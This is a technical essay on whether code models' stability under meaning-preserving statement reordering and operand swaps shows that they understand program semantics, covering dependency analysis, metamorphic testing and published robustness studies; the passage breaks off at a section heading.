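# Does stability under dependency-preserving statement reordering show that a code model understands program semantics?

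## What does a reordering test measure, and what is it said to show?

Many lines of a computer program can change places without any effect on what the program does. Here is a program of six lines:

```
a = 3
b = 5
a = a * 2
c = a + b
b = b - 1
return c - b
```

The first line stores 3 in `a`, and the second stores 5 in `b`. Neither line uses or changes the other's variable, so `b = 5` could come first. In both orders, `a` doubles to 6, `c` becomes 11, `b` drops to 4, and the program returns 7. A language model asked what each version returns should therefore give the same answer for both. A reordering test makes this comparison over many programs, and researchers often take an unchanged answer as a sign that the model understands the code.

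Other swaps change the result. If `b = b - 1` moves above `c = a + b`, the sum uses the smaller `b` and the program returns 6. There is a *dependency* between these two lines because one overwrites what the other reads, so their order has to stay the same. A dependency also arises when one statement decides whether another runs. A new order that respects every dependency is a *legal reordering*. One that violates a dependency and changes the result is a *breaking reordering*. Telling them apart takes more care in real code than in this six-line example.

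### Code models, program semantics and the usual tasks

A code model is a neural network, such as a language model, that takes program text as input. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies of such models and sorts the models into three groups. The first group is networks like code2vec, which turn a snippet of code into a list of numbers and are used for one narrow task. The second is models like CodeBERT, which learn from large collections of code by filling in hidden words or predicting the next one. The third is general-purpose language models like GPT-4, which are trained on code along with other text. The review's search ended in September 2024, so all of its studies concern models much weaker than today's.

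A program's semantics are the results and effects it produces for each input. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) uses a finer definition, in which a program's meaning is the collection of its traces. A trace is the sequence of states the program passes through on a given input. Reordering the six-line example changes its meaning under this definition but not the first. After one step, the original program has stored `a = 3` and the reordered one has stored `b = 5`, so their traces differ even though their results never do. People who call a reordering "meaning-preserving" mean that it preserves the results.

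Four tasks are common in these tests. In *output prediction*, the model states what a program returns for a given input, without running it. In *code completion*, it receives the beginning of a program and writes the rest, and researchers usually judge the finished program by running tests on it. In *function naming*, the model proposes a name for a function based on its body, and in *defect detection*, it decides whether a piece of code contains a bug.

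An unchanged answer is stronger evidence of understanding in some of these tasks than in others. Defect detection often has only two possible answers, and a model that always replies "no bug" will give the same answer after any reordering. In function naming, a changed answer needn't be a mistake, because one function can have several good names. In *Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code Semantics* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2024), a model called MagicCoder named a function `isPalindromeAndSumLessThen`, which describes it reasonably well. After the researchers swapped the function's two parameters, the model proposed `isSymmetric`, which is accurate but covers only half of what the function does. Output prediction is easier to judge because it has one right answer, which anyone can find by running the code.

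### Metamorphic testing

Reordering tests are based on metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed for ordinary software in *Metamorphic Testing* because testers often can't tell whether an output is right. Suppose a program reports that the shortest path between two points in a large network has length 34, which would be impractical to check by hand. If every link runs both ways, the shortest path in the opposite direction must have the same length, so the tester can swap the two endpoints and run the program again. If the two lengths differ, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without knowing the true length.

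If the lengths agree, the tester learns much less, since both could be wrong by the same amount. Chen and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in program checkers, a related technique, where a rejected output is definitely incorrect but an accepted one may still be wrong.

They also started from a particular bug they suspected and designed the second input so that it would probably expose that bug. For a program that solves systems of linear equations, they exchange two of the equations. The solution stays the same, but a faulty program may now pick a different number to divide by and go wrong in a different way. If the two outputs still agree, that is some evidence against the suspected bug, which would probably have made them differ. Tests of code models are often less targeted. The most common approach that Asgari and colleagues found is to apply a set of rewrites, either at random or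 in all cases, without any feedback from the model. By the 1998 standard, the value of a reordering test depends on how likely it is to make a model fail if the model doesn't understand the code.

When researchers apply the method to code models, the model is the software under test and a program's text is the input. All 45 studies in the review use it to measure robustness, meaning how well the model's predictions hold up when the program's text changes but its behaviour doesn't. Reordering is a minor technique in this literature. About 86% of the studies rename variables or functions, whereas 36% use any of the edits that Asgari and colleagues class as "trivial", a group that includes moving independent statements and swapping operands (writing `b + a` for `a + b`).

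A test can also require the model's answer to change. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, hid the comparison operator in a conditional and asked models to restore it. In one example, a function returns true if `a == b` and false otherwise. When they swapped the two branches, the correct operator became `!=`. A model that repeated its old answer would now be wrong, whereas it could pass a test in which the old answer stayed correct.

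### Stability, accuracy and sensitivity

Three measures need to be kept separate. *Stability* is the share of cases where the model's answer stays the same after a meaning-preserving change. *Accuracy after the change* is the share of cases where the model's answer for the changed program is right. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases where the answer changes after an edit that alters the program's meaning. The table shows the answers four imaginary models give for each version of the six-line example, with the correct result in the column heading.

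| Imaginary model | Original (7) | First two lines exchanged (7) | `b = b - 1` moved above `c = a + b` (6) | Stable? | Right after the legal reordering? | Sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces every line | 7 | 7 | 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| Repeats a remembered answer | 7 | 7 | 7 | yes | yes | no |
| Adds the first two numbers in the text | 8 | 8 | 8 | yes | no | no |
| Guesses at random | 9 | 4 | 2 | no | no | yes |

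Stability doesn't distinguish the first three models. Checking their answers against the true result rules out the one that adds the first two numbers, but only a breaking reordering distinguishes the model that traces the program from the one that remembers an answer. Sensitivity alone is no better than stability alone, because the random guesser passes a sensitivity test.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. If a model gets 80 out of 100 programs right both before and after a reordering, ten answers may still have gone from right to wrong while ten others went from wrong to right. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of models that write formal checks for hardware designs, therefore counts correct-to-wrong transitions separately from overall accuracy.

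Another remedy is to build correctness into the definition. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, call a model robust if it *correctly* predicts a program's output and continues to do so after changes that preserve the program's semantics. They rewrote programs from CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, by making changes such as swapping operands and inserting code that has no effect. With these rewrites, accuracy fell from 99% to about 76% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and from 99% to about 96% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Both models date from late 2025, and the researchers ran them on default settings, so the results may not reflect the best either could do. But the definition is clearly better than stability alone, because a model that is consistently wrong no longer counts as robust.

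### From stability to understanding

The inference that people draw from these tests goes roughly like this:

1. A model that understands what code does gives the same answer when independent statements change places.
2. This model gives the same answer when independent statements change places.
3. So this model understands what the code does.

Few researchers say outright that stability under reordering shows understanding, and most would presumably offer it as evidence, not proof, but similar claims have been published. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, state that when a rewrite has little effect on a model's completions, this "indicates a better understanding" of the concept behind the rewrite. One of their rewrites swaps independent statements. Ahmed and colleagues conclude from their operator experiments that code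 models learn a robust representation of "computational semantics". Their argument is stronger because it relies on the models' answers being correct, not merely unchanged.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, since something other than understanding might also leave an answer unchanged. The reverse inference is stronger. If understanding does bring stability, a model whose answers change when two independent lines are swapped has failed to understand something, at least in those cases. But people who understand a program perfectly well also make slips, so one changed answer shouldn't count for much. A reordering test is therefore better at showing that a model lacks understanding than at showing that it has it, just as the shortest-path test is better at finding bugs than at certifying programs.

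The first premise is also slightly off. Order usually matters in code, so understanding code can't consist in ignoring it. Hooda and colleagues themselves remark that code completion is useful only when it is sensitive to the order of statements. A competent reader can tell which swaps matter and which don't, and a test made up entirely of harmless swaps examines only half of that ability.

Nguyen and colleagues ask for both halves. They score a model's robustness on *n* programs as the average similarity between its answer to each original program, *oᵢ*, and its answer to the edited version, *oᵢ′*:

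Robustness = (1/*n*) Σ sim(*oᵢ*, *oᵢ′*)

Sensitivity is one minus the same average, calculated on edits that change the program's meaning, whereas stability is calculated on edits that preserve it. Both scores should be near 1. A model that always gives the same answer scores 1 on stability and 0 on sensitivity.

They tried this on four models, including GPT-3.5 and Meta's Code Llama. When the models summarised code in English, similarity under meaning-preserving edits averaged about 0.9, but sensitivity to meaning-altering edits was only about 0.1. For example, when the researchers negated the conditions in a function that checks for prime numbers, so that it returned false for every number from 2 upwards, Code Llama's summary stayed much the same. Some of the gap may come from the measure, since two summaries can share nearly all their words and still disagree on the point that matters.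 Output prediction avoids that problem. On that task, the models kept their answer in 64% of cases after a meaning-preserving edit and changed it in 47% of cases after a meaning-altering one. The 47% may be less bad than it looks, because a function with altered behaviour can still return the old value on a particular input. The models are also old, first released in 2022 and 2023. Still, the summary results show how a high robustness score alone can suggest that a model tracks what code does more closely than it really does.

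### Three senses of "understand"

Some of the disagreement over these results is about what "understand" means. In the most modest sense, a model understands code if it gives right answers about programs and inputs that are new to it. Tests can provide direct evidence of this, provided that they check for right answers and the cases really are new. But this standard is harder to meet than a headline score suggests. Spiess and colleagues kept CRUXEval's programs the same and gave each one ten new inputs. GPT-5.2 was right on about 80% of the individual inputs, but it got all ten right for only 56% of the programs. Gemini 3 Pro got all ten right for 97%. One would expect a model that really grasps what a function does to perform more like Gemini 3 Pro.

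A more ambitious sense of understanding requires the model to represent the program's state internally, such as the current value of `a`, as the computation proceeds. Jin and Rinard looked for such representations in a small model they trained on 500,000 random programs for a simulated robot on a grid. Each program came with examples of starting and finishing grids, but the training text never included the states in between. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity as it wrote a program, to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The best probe reached about 82% accuracy by the end of training.

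The probe might have learned to run the programs itself. To check this, Jin and Rinard trained new probes on an altered version of the language, in which the commands had different meanings. Those probes did worse, which suggests that the model's internal activity was organised around the real meanings. However, the programs had no loops or branches, and finding a state inside a model doesn't show that the model's answers depend on it. A reordering test compares only answers, so it can't detect such states directly and can at most make them a better or worse explanation of the answers.

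The last sense of understanding is philosophical. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, so a system trained only on form cannot in principle learn it. Bender's slides for the University of Washington's *Neural language models* lecture illustrate this with a model that has read all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but no outputs, and must then give the result of running a program. On this view, the test is unfair because nothing in the training data shows what the machine is supposed to do. Ahmed and colleagues set communicative intent aside and ask about a "much more restricted form" of understanding, which seems the right choice for this kind of evidence. Reordering two assignments can help show whether a model gets programs right, and perhaps whether it keeps track of their state, but not whether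 a system trained only on form can learn meaning.

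## Which reorderings and operand swaps leave a program's meaning unchanged?

Compilers often rearrange code to make it run faster, so they need rules for when two statements can safely change places. Mateev, Menon and Pingali, in *Fractal Symbolic Analysis for Program Transformations*, give the usual ones. If statement S1 runs before statement S2, the data they handle can fix their order in any of these ways:

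- **Read after write** (flow dependency): S1 may write to a memory location that S2 reads. `a = 3` has to stay above `a = a * 2`, which needs the 3.
- **Write after read** (anti-dependency): S1 may read a location that S2 writes. `c = a + b` has to stay above `b = b - 1`, or it will use the wrong `b`.
- **Write after write** (output dependency): both may write to the same location. `x = 1` followed by `x = 2` leaves `x` at 2, and the opposite order leaves it at 1.

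Two statements that merely read the same variable don't constrain each other.

There is also *control dependency*, where a condition decides whether a statement runs. Cartwright and Felleisen (1989), in *The Semantics of Program Dependence*, say that a condition controls a statement if some paths from the condition pass through the statement and others miss it. This usually matches the indentation, but not always:

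```
if n == 0:
    return 0
x = 100 / n
```

The last line runs only when `n` isn't 0, even though it's outside the `if`. Moving it to the top would make the program crash when `n` is 0.

### SpecEval's rule, and what it misses

Researchers who test code models need a rule that a script can apply. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SpecEval*, wrote a clear one for their benchmark, which asks models to judge and write formal descriptions of 204 Java programs. It applies to two adjacent statements in the same basic block, meaning a stretch of code with no branches into or out of it. Let def(S) be the set of variables that statement S assigns and use(S) the set that it reads. The two statements can be swapped if

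- def(S1) ∩ def(S2) = ∅, which excludes write after write;
- use(S1) ∩ def(S2) = ∅, which excludes write after read;
- def(S1) ∩ use(S2) = ∅, which excludes read after write.

Each line means that the two sets share no variable. `a = 3` and `b = 5` meet all the conditions, since they assign different variables and read none. `c = a + b` and `b = b - 1` fail the middle condition because the first reads `b` and the second assigns it. Control dependency isn't a problem within a basic block, since either all of its statements run or none do, unless one crashes.

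A script can repeatedly apply a rule for swapping neighbouring statements to produce larger reorderings. Mateev and colleagues prove that a new order is equivalent to the old one if every pair of statements whose order it reverses could be safely swapped when adjacent.

Ma and colleagues describe their definition as "safe". That is true of code that only does arithmetic on simple variables, but consider these two lines:

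```
print("A")
print("B")
```

Neither line assigns or reads a variable, so all the sets are empty and all three conditions hold. But swapping the lines changes the output from A then B to B then A. One fix is to treat the output as a hidden variable that every `print` changes, so that two prints conflict like any other pair of writes to the same variable. Reading input, writing to a file and drawing the next random number need the same treatment.

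Whether swapping two print statements changes a program's meaning depends partly on the definition of meaning. Horwitz and Reps, in *The Use of Program Dependence Graphs in Software Engineering* (1992), define behaviour separately at each point in a program, so an output statement's behaviour is the sequence of values it writes. Their sample program ends by printing a circle's area and then its circumference. If those two lines changed places, each would still write the same number, so by this definition the program's behaviour would be the same. But the numbers would appear in the opposite order, which someone reading the printout would consider a change.

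*Aliasing* causes a different kind of trouble. Here the names don't overlap either:

```
x[0] = 9
n = y[0]
```

If an earlier line said `y = x`, then in Python both names refer to the same list, and swapping these two lines changes `n`. Mateev and colleagues' definitions account for this because they refer to memory locations, not names, and use the word "may". A compiler that can't rule out that `x` and `y` are the same list must assume they are. It will therefore reject some harmless swaps, which is a reasonable trade-off for not breaking programs. Function calls need similar caution, since a function can change data that its caller never mentions.

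Exceptions, the errors that interrupt a running program, can also make order matter. `p = 10 / n` and `q = int(text)` share no variables, but if `n` is 0 and `text` is "abc", either line would fail, and their order determines whether the program reports a division by zero or an invalid number. If the surrounding code handles only one of these errors, one version continues and the other stops. Moving a `print` past a line that might crash can also change whether its message appears.

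### The legal orders of the six-line example

None of these complications arise in the six-line example, so its dependencies are easy to draw:

```
1: a = 3 --> 3: a = a * 2 --> 4: c = a + b --> 5: b = b - 1 --> 6: return c - b
                                  ^
2: b = 5 -------------------------+
```

The arrow from line 4 to line 5 marks a write after read. The other arrows mark reads after writes, though line 3 also overwrites what line 1 wrote. There are also dependencies between lines 1 and 4, lines 2 and 5, and lines 4 and 6, but the arrows shown already fix their order.

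Lines 1, 3, 4 and 5 form a chain, so their order can't change. Only `b = 5` can move, and it has to come before line 4. It can go at the top, after `a = 3` or after `a = a * 2`. Of the 120 possible orders of the five assignments, 3 are legal, including the original.

What happens in the other 117? If the variables have no values before the program starts, the full count is as follows:

| When `c = a + b` runs | Outcome | Number of orders |
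|---|---|---|
| After `a` doubles, before `b` drops | returns 7 | 3 |
| After `a` doubles and `b` drops | returns 6 | 6 |
| Before either happens | returns 4 | 4 |
| After `b` drops, before `a` doubles | returns 3 | 3 |
| Any time, but some line reads a variable that has no value yet | crashes | 104 |

The breaking reordering described earlier, which swaps lines 4 and 5, is one of the six that return 6. Swapping lines 3 and 4 instead makes `c` equal to 3 + 5 = 8, and the program then subtracts 4 and returns 4. In this program, every order that violates a dependency changes the result. Most of these orders crash, and a reader can tell they will without doing any arithmetic, so random shuffles are a poor source of hard test cases.

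### Partial orders and the dependence-graph theorem

The dependencies form a *partial order*, which fixes the order of some pairs of statements and allows the other pairs in either order. A legal reordering is any sequence of all the statements that respects this order. A script can produce one by *topological sorting*, in which it repeatedly picks any statement whose required predecessors it has already placed.

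In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this method to whole Python projects. They reorder function and class definitions, not the statements inside functions. A function can be defined before another function it calls, because its body doesn't run until it is called. But a class must come after any class it extends, and any name used in a default argument must already exist. Their graph therefore records which names each definition needs when Python reaches it, and they pick a random order that satisfies these dependencies.

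A *program dependence graph* has a node for each statement and an arrow for each dependency. (SymC, a code model discussed later, relies on the symmetries of such graphs.) Horwitz, Prins and Reps (1988) proved in *On the Adequacy of Program Dependence Graphs for Representing Programs* that if two programs have isomorphic graphs, meaning the same statements connected in the same way, then the programs are "strongly equivalent". Reps and Yang explain in *The Semantics of Program Slicing* that this means that from any starting state, either both programs finish with the same final values or neither finishes normally.

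The theorem compares the graphs of two finished programs rather than checking a new order against the old arrows. The graphs that Reps and Yang describe don't have write-after-read arrows, but they still differ if `b = b - 1` moves above `c = a + b`. The assignment to `c` then gets its `b` from `b = b - 1` instead of from `b = 5`, so a read-after-write arrow starts at a different node.

Sometimes those arrows aren't enough, as in this program:

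```
x = 0
if p: x = 1
if q: x = 2
return x
```

Any of the three assignments could supply the returned value, whichever order the two `if` lines are in. But when `p` and `q` are both true, the original returns 2 and the swapped version returns 1. The graph therefore has an extra kind of arrow, a def-order dependency, to record which of two assignments comes first when both could supply a value to the same later statement.

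The theorem covers only a small language. Its variables hold single values, and its programs consist of assignments, `if` statements and `while` loops, plus a final line that names the variables whose values matter. Raghavan's lecture slides *PDGs and Slicing* list what this kind of theory leaves out, including pointers, arrays, dynamic memory, `break` statements and any exception that doesn't end the program. Ito (2018), in *Semantical Equivalence of the Control Flow Graph and the Program Dependence Graph*, proved a related result for less structured control flow, such as loops that test their condition at the end, but his language still has only assignments, conditions and a return. Real Python or Java uses nearly everything on Raghavan's list, so a tool that reorders real code has to handle those features separately, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the reordered code keeps its meaning.

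Strong equivalence also treats crashes and endless loops alike, so two programs that fail with different error messages count as equivalent. Cartwright and Felleisen found that a program and its graph can differ in whether they finish when the graph is itself run as a program that computes only the values it needs. Their example is, in effect, `y = 1; x = e; x = 2`, where evaluating `e` never finishes. The program gets stuck at `x = e` when run line by line, but the graph can still produce `y = 1` and `x = 2` because nothing uses the value of `e`. The two agree whenever the ordinary program finishes.

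### Some illegal orders preserve meaning too

The theorem works in one direction only. Programs with matching graphs behave alike, but programs that behave alike needn't have matching graphs. A very short example shows why:

```
x += 1
x += 2
```

Both lines read and write `x`, so all three data dependencies hold between them, and SpecEval's rule forbids the swap. But if `x` is a whole number, both orders add 3. The dependency rules are based only on which locations a statement reads or writes, not on what it does there, so they can't account for additions giving the same result in any order.

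Mateev and colleagues give a less obvious case:

```
a = 2 * a
b = 2 * b
a = a + b
```

The dependency rules allow only two orders, the original and the one that exchanges the first two lines. But reversing the whole program also preserves its meaning. If the starting values are A and B, the original and reversed programs both end with `a` equal to 2(A + B) and `b` equal to 2B. Four of the six possible orders give these values, so here the rules miss half of the orders that preserve meaning. In practice, dependence analysis rejects a useful rearrangement of LU factorization with pivoting, a standard method for solving systems of equations, and researchers designed their own analysis to recover it.

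Violating a dependency doesn't always change a program's result, which matters when testing models. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) introduces CETBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if two programs are equivalent. It creates some of its non-equivalent pairs by swapping statements that depend on each other. If a benchmark swapped `x += 1` and `x += 2` this way and labelled the pair non-equivalent without running the code, a model that correctly called the two versions equivalent would be marked wrong. The six-line example avoids this problem because all its illegal orders change the outcome.

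### Why reordering is the easy part of equivalence

For programs in general, no checker can accept all the changes that preserve meaning and reject all others, because, as Horwitz and Reps note, equivalence of behaviour is undecidable. The standard proof starts with any program P and a function `f(n)` that runs P for `n` steps, then returns 1 if P has finished and 0 if it hasn't. P never finishes if and only if `f` is equivalent to a function that always returns 0. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

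Legal reorderings avoid the problem because they are a special case in which a script can approve a swap by comparing a few small sets, without working out what the program computes. Quicksort and mergesort produce the same sorted list through quite different steps, and no reordering of statements turns one into the other. A model could therefore handle every legal reordering correctly and still be unable to tell that two sorting functions do the same job.

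### Operand swaps

Whether swapping the two sides of an operator preserves a program's meaning depends on what the operands are. This is true of both kinds of swap that Asgari and colleagues distinguish: symmetric swaps, such as `a + b` to `b + a`, and asymmetric ones, such as `a > b` to `b < a`, which also mirror the operator.

String concatenation is the most familiar exception. In Java, `+` joins its operands if either one is a string (Java Language Specification, *15.18. Additive Operators*), so swapping the operands of `"ab" + "cd"` changes the result from "abcd" to "cdab". In Python, `+` joins both strings and lists. A script can't determine from `a + b` alone whether the swap is safe. It needs the types of `a` and `b`, which Python code often doesn't state.

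Even with whole numbers, swapping the operands of an addition can change the result if one of them is a function call that does more than return a value. The blog post *commutativity with side effects* (2021) describes this problem in a tool for rewriting Java programs. The blogger had thought the rule "`a + b` becomes `b + a`" too obvious to question. In the post's example, a counter starts at 0. One method reads the counter, and another adds 1 to it and returns the new value. The sum of the two calls is 0 + 1 = 1 if the read comes first, but 1 + 1 = 2 if the increment comes first. The Java specification says, in *15.17.2 Additive Operators (+ and -) for Numeric Types*, that addition is commutative "if the operand expressions have no side effects".

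Logical operators have an order of their own because of *short-circuit evaluation*. Java normally evaluates every operand before it applies an operator, but *15.6.2 Operands before Operation*, another part of the specification, makes an exception for `&&` and `||` (and for the conditional operator `? :`). If the left side already settles the answer, the right side never runs. Python's `and` and `or` work the same way, and programmers rely on this for protection:

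```
if d != 0 and n / d > 2:
```

When `d` is 0, this line skips the division. With the operands swapped, it divides by zero and crashes. In Python, a swap can also change the result because `or` returns one of its operands instead of true or false. For example, `name or "guest"` gives the name if there is one, whereas `"guest" or name` always gives "guest". Such swaps are safe if both sides only read simple true-or-false values. That is presumably the usual case in hardware designs, and *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* treats the order of such operands there as irrelevant to the intended behaviour.

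For ordinary numbers, `a < b` and `b > a` always give the same result. They also agree when one value is NaN ("not a number", the result of certain invalid calculations), because any `<`, `>` or `>=` comparison with NaN is false. CETBench instead rewrites `a < b` as `not (a >= b)`, which changes the result from false to true when one value is NaN, because `a >= b` is false and `not` reverses it.

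Many languages let programmers redefine operators for their own types. According to the Python reference manual, `<` and `>` are each other's "reflection", but the methods behind them can return any value. In *Comparison operators called in reverse order for subclasses with no override*, Dickinson (2014) defined a class whose `<` always returns true and whose `>` always returns false. If `x` and `y` are objects of that class, `x < y` is true and `y > x` is false. He also defined addition for the class so that `x + 1` gives 1729 and `1 + x` gives 42. The class is contrived, but order also matters in matrix multiplication, which is widely used.

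Computers usually store decimal fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Swapping the two sides of a single floating-point addition doesn't change the result, because the exact sum is the same either way and so is the rounded one. But according to the specification, floating-point addition isn't *associative*, so the grouping of a longer sum matters. `a + b + c` means `(a + b) + c`. Swapping `a` and `b` keeps the grouping, but swapping `b` and `c` produces `(a + c) + b`, which may round differently. Swapping the statements in `x += 1; x += 2` can change the result for the same reason. If `x` starts as the floating-point number 10,000,000,000,000,000, the original order gives a result ending in 2 and the swapped order gives one ending in 4.

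Grouping also causes errors with whole numbers if a script swaps operands based only on neighbouring text. In `a - b + c`, the operands of `+` are `a - b` and `c`, so swapping `b` and `c` to get `a - c + b` changes the result.

### How often published rewrites go wrong

Published tools do contain mistakes like these. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, wanted to improve software that detects security flaws by showing it several equivalent versions of each function. They found 28 publications describing 94 rewrites that were supposed to preserve meaning. Five of the publications included statement reordering, and three included operand swaps. The researchers took 39 rewrites from four publications that shared usable code, applied them to C and C++ functions from open-source projects, and checked up to 20 results of each rewrite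 by hand. They found that 23 of the 39 changed what the code did in at least one case.

One faulty rewrite moved the definition of a loop counter into the loop. This is safe if nothing outside the loop uses the counter, but in the example given, a second loop also used it, and the variable no longer existed there. Another rewrite renamed variables without accounting for functions that contain assembly code (low-level instructions embedded in the C).

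A rewrite failed the check after a single bad result, even if it worked nearly everywhere else, so the 23 failures out of 39 don't mean that 59% of rewritten programs were wrong. Some of the errors probably arose because Hort and colleagues used the tools on code that the tools' makers hadn't planned for. A few of the 16 rewrites that passed may also be faulty, because a rewrite that breaks 5% of programs has about a 36% chance of passing 20 random checks.

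Errors of this kind distort a stability score in an awkward direction. Suppose that a share *e* of the supposedly harmless edits in a test actually change the right answer. Let *s* be the model's stability on the sound edits and *d* the share of faulty edits on which its answer changes. The score that the researchers measure is then

measured stability = (1 − *e*)*s* + *e*(1 − *d*)

If 10% of the edits are faulty, a model that traces every program correctly (*s* = 1, *d* = 1) scores 0.90, while a model that always repeats its old answer (*s* = 1, *d* = 0) scores 1.00. The first model scores lower because it correctly changes its answer when a faulty edit changes what the program does.

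However, faulty edits can't explain all the instability. Hort and colleagues tested two flaw detectors, and even with the 16 rewrites that passed the check, the detectors changed their answers in 49% of cases, about as often as two coin flips would differ. Both detectors were small models fine-tuned for this one task, so the result is weak evidence about current general-purpose models.

In output prediction, researchers can guard against faulty edits by running the edited program and scoring the model against its actual output. A faulty edit then doesn't distort accuracy, because the correct answer changes with the program. Tasks such as function naming can't be scored this way, so researchers need to check that the edits preserve behaviour. Chen, Yang and colleagues run each reordered project's own tests and keep a version only if the tests that used to pass still do and the bug the model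 is supposed to fix is still there. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) describes a stricter policy of discarding any automatically generated rewrite that changes the behaviour of even one validation program. Passing such tests doesn't prove equivalence, but running them would probably have caught the missing loop counter, because that code no longer compiles.

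## How stable are code models when independent statements change places?

Most of the direct evidence is a few years old. In the clearest test, Hooda and colleagues examined ten models in 2024, including StarCoder and several sizes of Llama 2, Code Llama and PaLM 2. Each coding problem came with a description, a correct solution and unit tests, which check a program's results on particular inputs. A script swapped two independent blocks of statements in the first 75% of the solution, ran the unit tests to confirm that the new version still worked, then deleted the last 25% of both versions. The model received the description and the remaining code and had to write the ending.

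With the six-line example, this would mean swapping `a = 3` and `b = 5`, removing the last line or two, and asking the model to finish each version. Since the swap is always above the cut, the same ending is correct for both. The model only has to write an ending that passes the unit tests each time, even if the two endings differ.

Let A be 1 if a completed program passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't. The *average mutation effect* over *n* problems is then

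Average mutation effect = (1/*n*) Σ |A(swapped) − A(original)|

The effect uses absolute values, so a problem counts whether the swap makes the model fail or succeed. If a swap turns five passes into failures and three failures into passes among 100 problems, the effect is 8%, although accuracy falls by only 2 points.

Across 1,624 pairs of programs, the effect of swapping independent blocks ranged from 4.76% for the largest Code Llama to 13.45% for the smallest Llama 2. The researchers tested five kinds of change on two groups of problems, and this swap had the smallest effect in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and problem group. The largest effect was 34.07%, also for the smallest Llama 2, and came from renaming a variable partway through the program, from the point where it received a new value. Larger models were more stable. On the easier group of problems, the effect of the swap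 on Llama 2 fell from 13.45% with 7 billion parameters to 5.54% with 70 billion.

These percentages leave out problems that the model failed both ways, because we learn little about the swap from two failures. That is reasonable, but it makes the effect look bigger. If the model in the example above passed both versions of 52 problems and failed both versions of 40, the effect is 8 out of 60, or 13%, rather than 8 out of 100. Hooda and colleagues also state a stricter rule elsewhere, which keeps only problems that the model could solve in their original form. That rule would drop the three problems that the model solved only after the swap, and the effect would be 5 out of 57, or 9%. Leaving out the double failures matters most for weak models, which have many of them.

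Hooda and colleagues also looked for a link between StarCoder's results and its training data, but only for a different change, which reverses the condition of an `if` statement and exchanges its branches. In the training data, `>` appears 3.8 times as often as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered the share of correct completions by 16.92%, while the opposite replacement lowered it by 1.48%. The pattern was similar for `==` and `!=` (13.21% against 7.37%) and for `<` and `>=` (5% against 0%). This suggests that StarCoder did better with more common operators, although three pairs aren't many. Nobody seems to have done the same count for statement order to see whether models do worse when a swap produces an unusual order.

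### Newer models under other rewrites

Spiess and colleagues tested 14 newer models on output prediction. Eleven were open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers swapped operands, exchanged the branches of `if` statements, converted between `for` and `while` loops, and inserted code that has no effect. They report one accuracy figure for all of these rewrites together. The branch exchange is called BlockSwap, but it differs from the swap that Hooda and colleagues made. None of the rewrites changes the order of independent statements, so the results are only indirect evidence about reordering.

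GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about 23 points under these rewrites, but that of several small models barely changed. Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B, for example, went from 42.63% to 42.98%. Measured by change in accuracy, it was more robust than GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 still got far more of the rewritten programs right.

When the researchers tested Qwen on ten new inputs per program, it predicted about 42% of the individual outputs correctly, but it got all ten right for only 16.81% of the programs. This suggests that Qwen's steady 43% does not reflect a firm grasp of 43% of the programs.

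The last column of this table shows how often each model would get all ten predictions right if its errors were independent, with every prediction equally likely to be right whatever the program. For Qwen, that is 0.4181 to the tenth power, or about 0.02%.

| Model | Original programs | Rewritten programs | New inputs, average | All ten new inputs right | All ten right if errors were independent |
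|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 40.0% | 40.5% | 37.5% | 4.4% | under 0.01% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 42.6% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 16.8% | 0.02% |
| Nemotron 7B | 47.0% | 37.2% | 43.3% | 4.4% | 0.02% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 94% |

All six models got all ten inputs right for more programs than they would have if their errors were independent, most of them by a wide margin, so their errors cluster in particular programs. Some clustering is inevitable because some programs are easier than others. For example, a function that returns the same value for almost any input is easy to get right ten times. But if Qwen had got every input right for some programs and every input wrong for the rest, it would have got all ten right for about 42% of programs. The actual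 figure is well below that, so Qwen must have got some inputs right and others wrong for many programs.

The small DeepSeek model shows even more clearly that accuracy can be stable under rewriting when a model has only a patchy grasp of what the programs do. Its accuracy was just as stable as Qwen's, yet it got all ten inputs right for only 4.4% of the programs.

The columns cover somewhat different programs, so small differences between them mean little. CRUXEval has 800 functions, but the percentages for the rewritten programs fit a total of 712. The test with new inputs used 684, since some functions accept too few different inputs. If Qwen did unusually well or badly on the 88 functions missing from the rewritten set, its original accuracy on the other 712 may be a few points lower or higher than its accuracy on all 800. The missing functions can't explain the result for GPT-5.2, which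 got only about six of the original functions wrong.

### Changed answers and changed correctness

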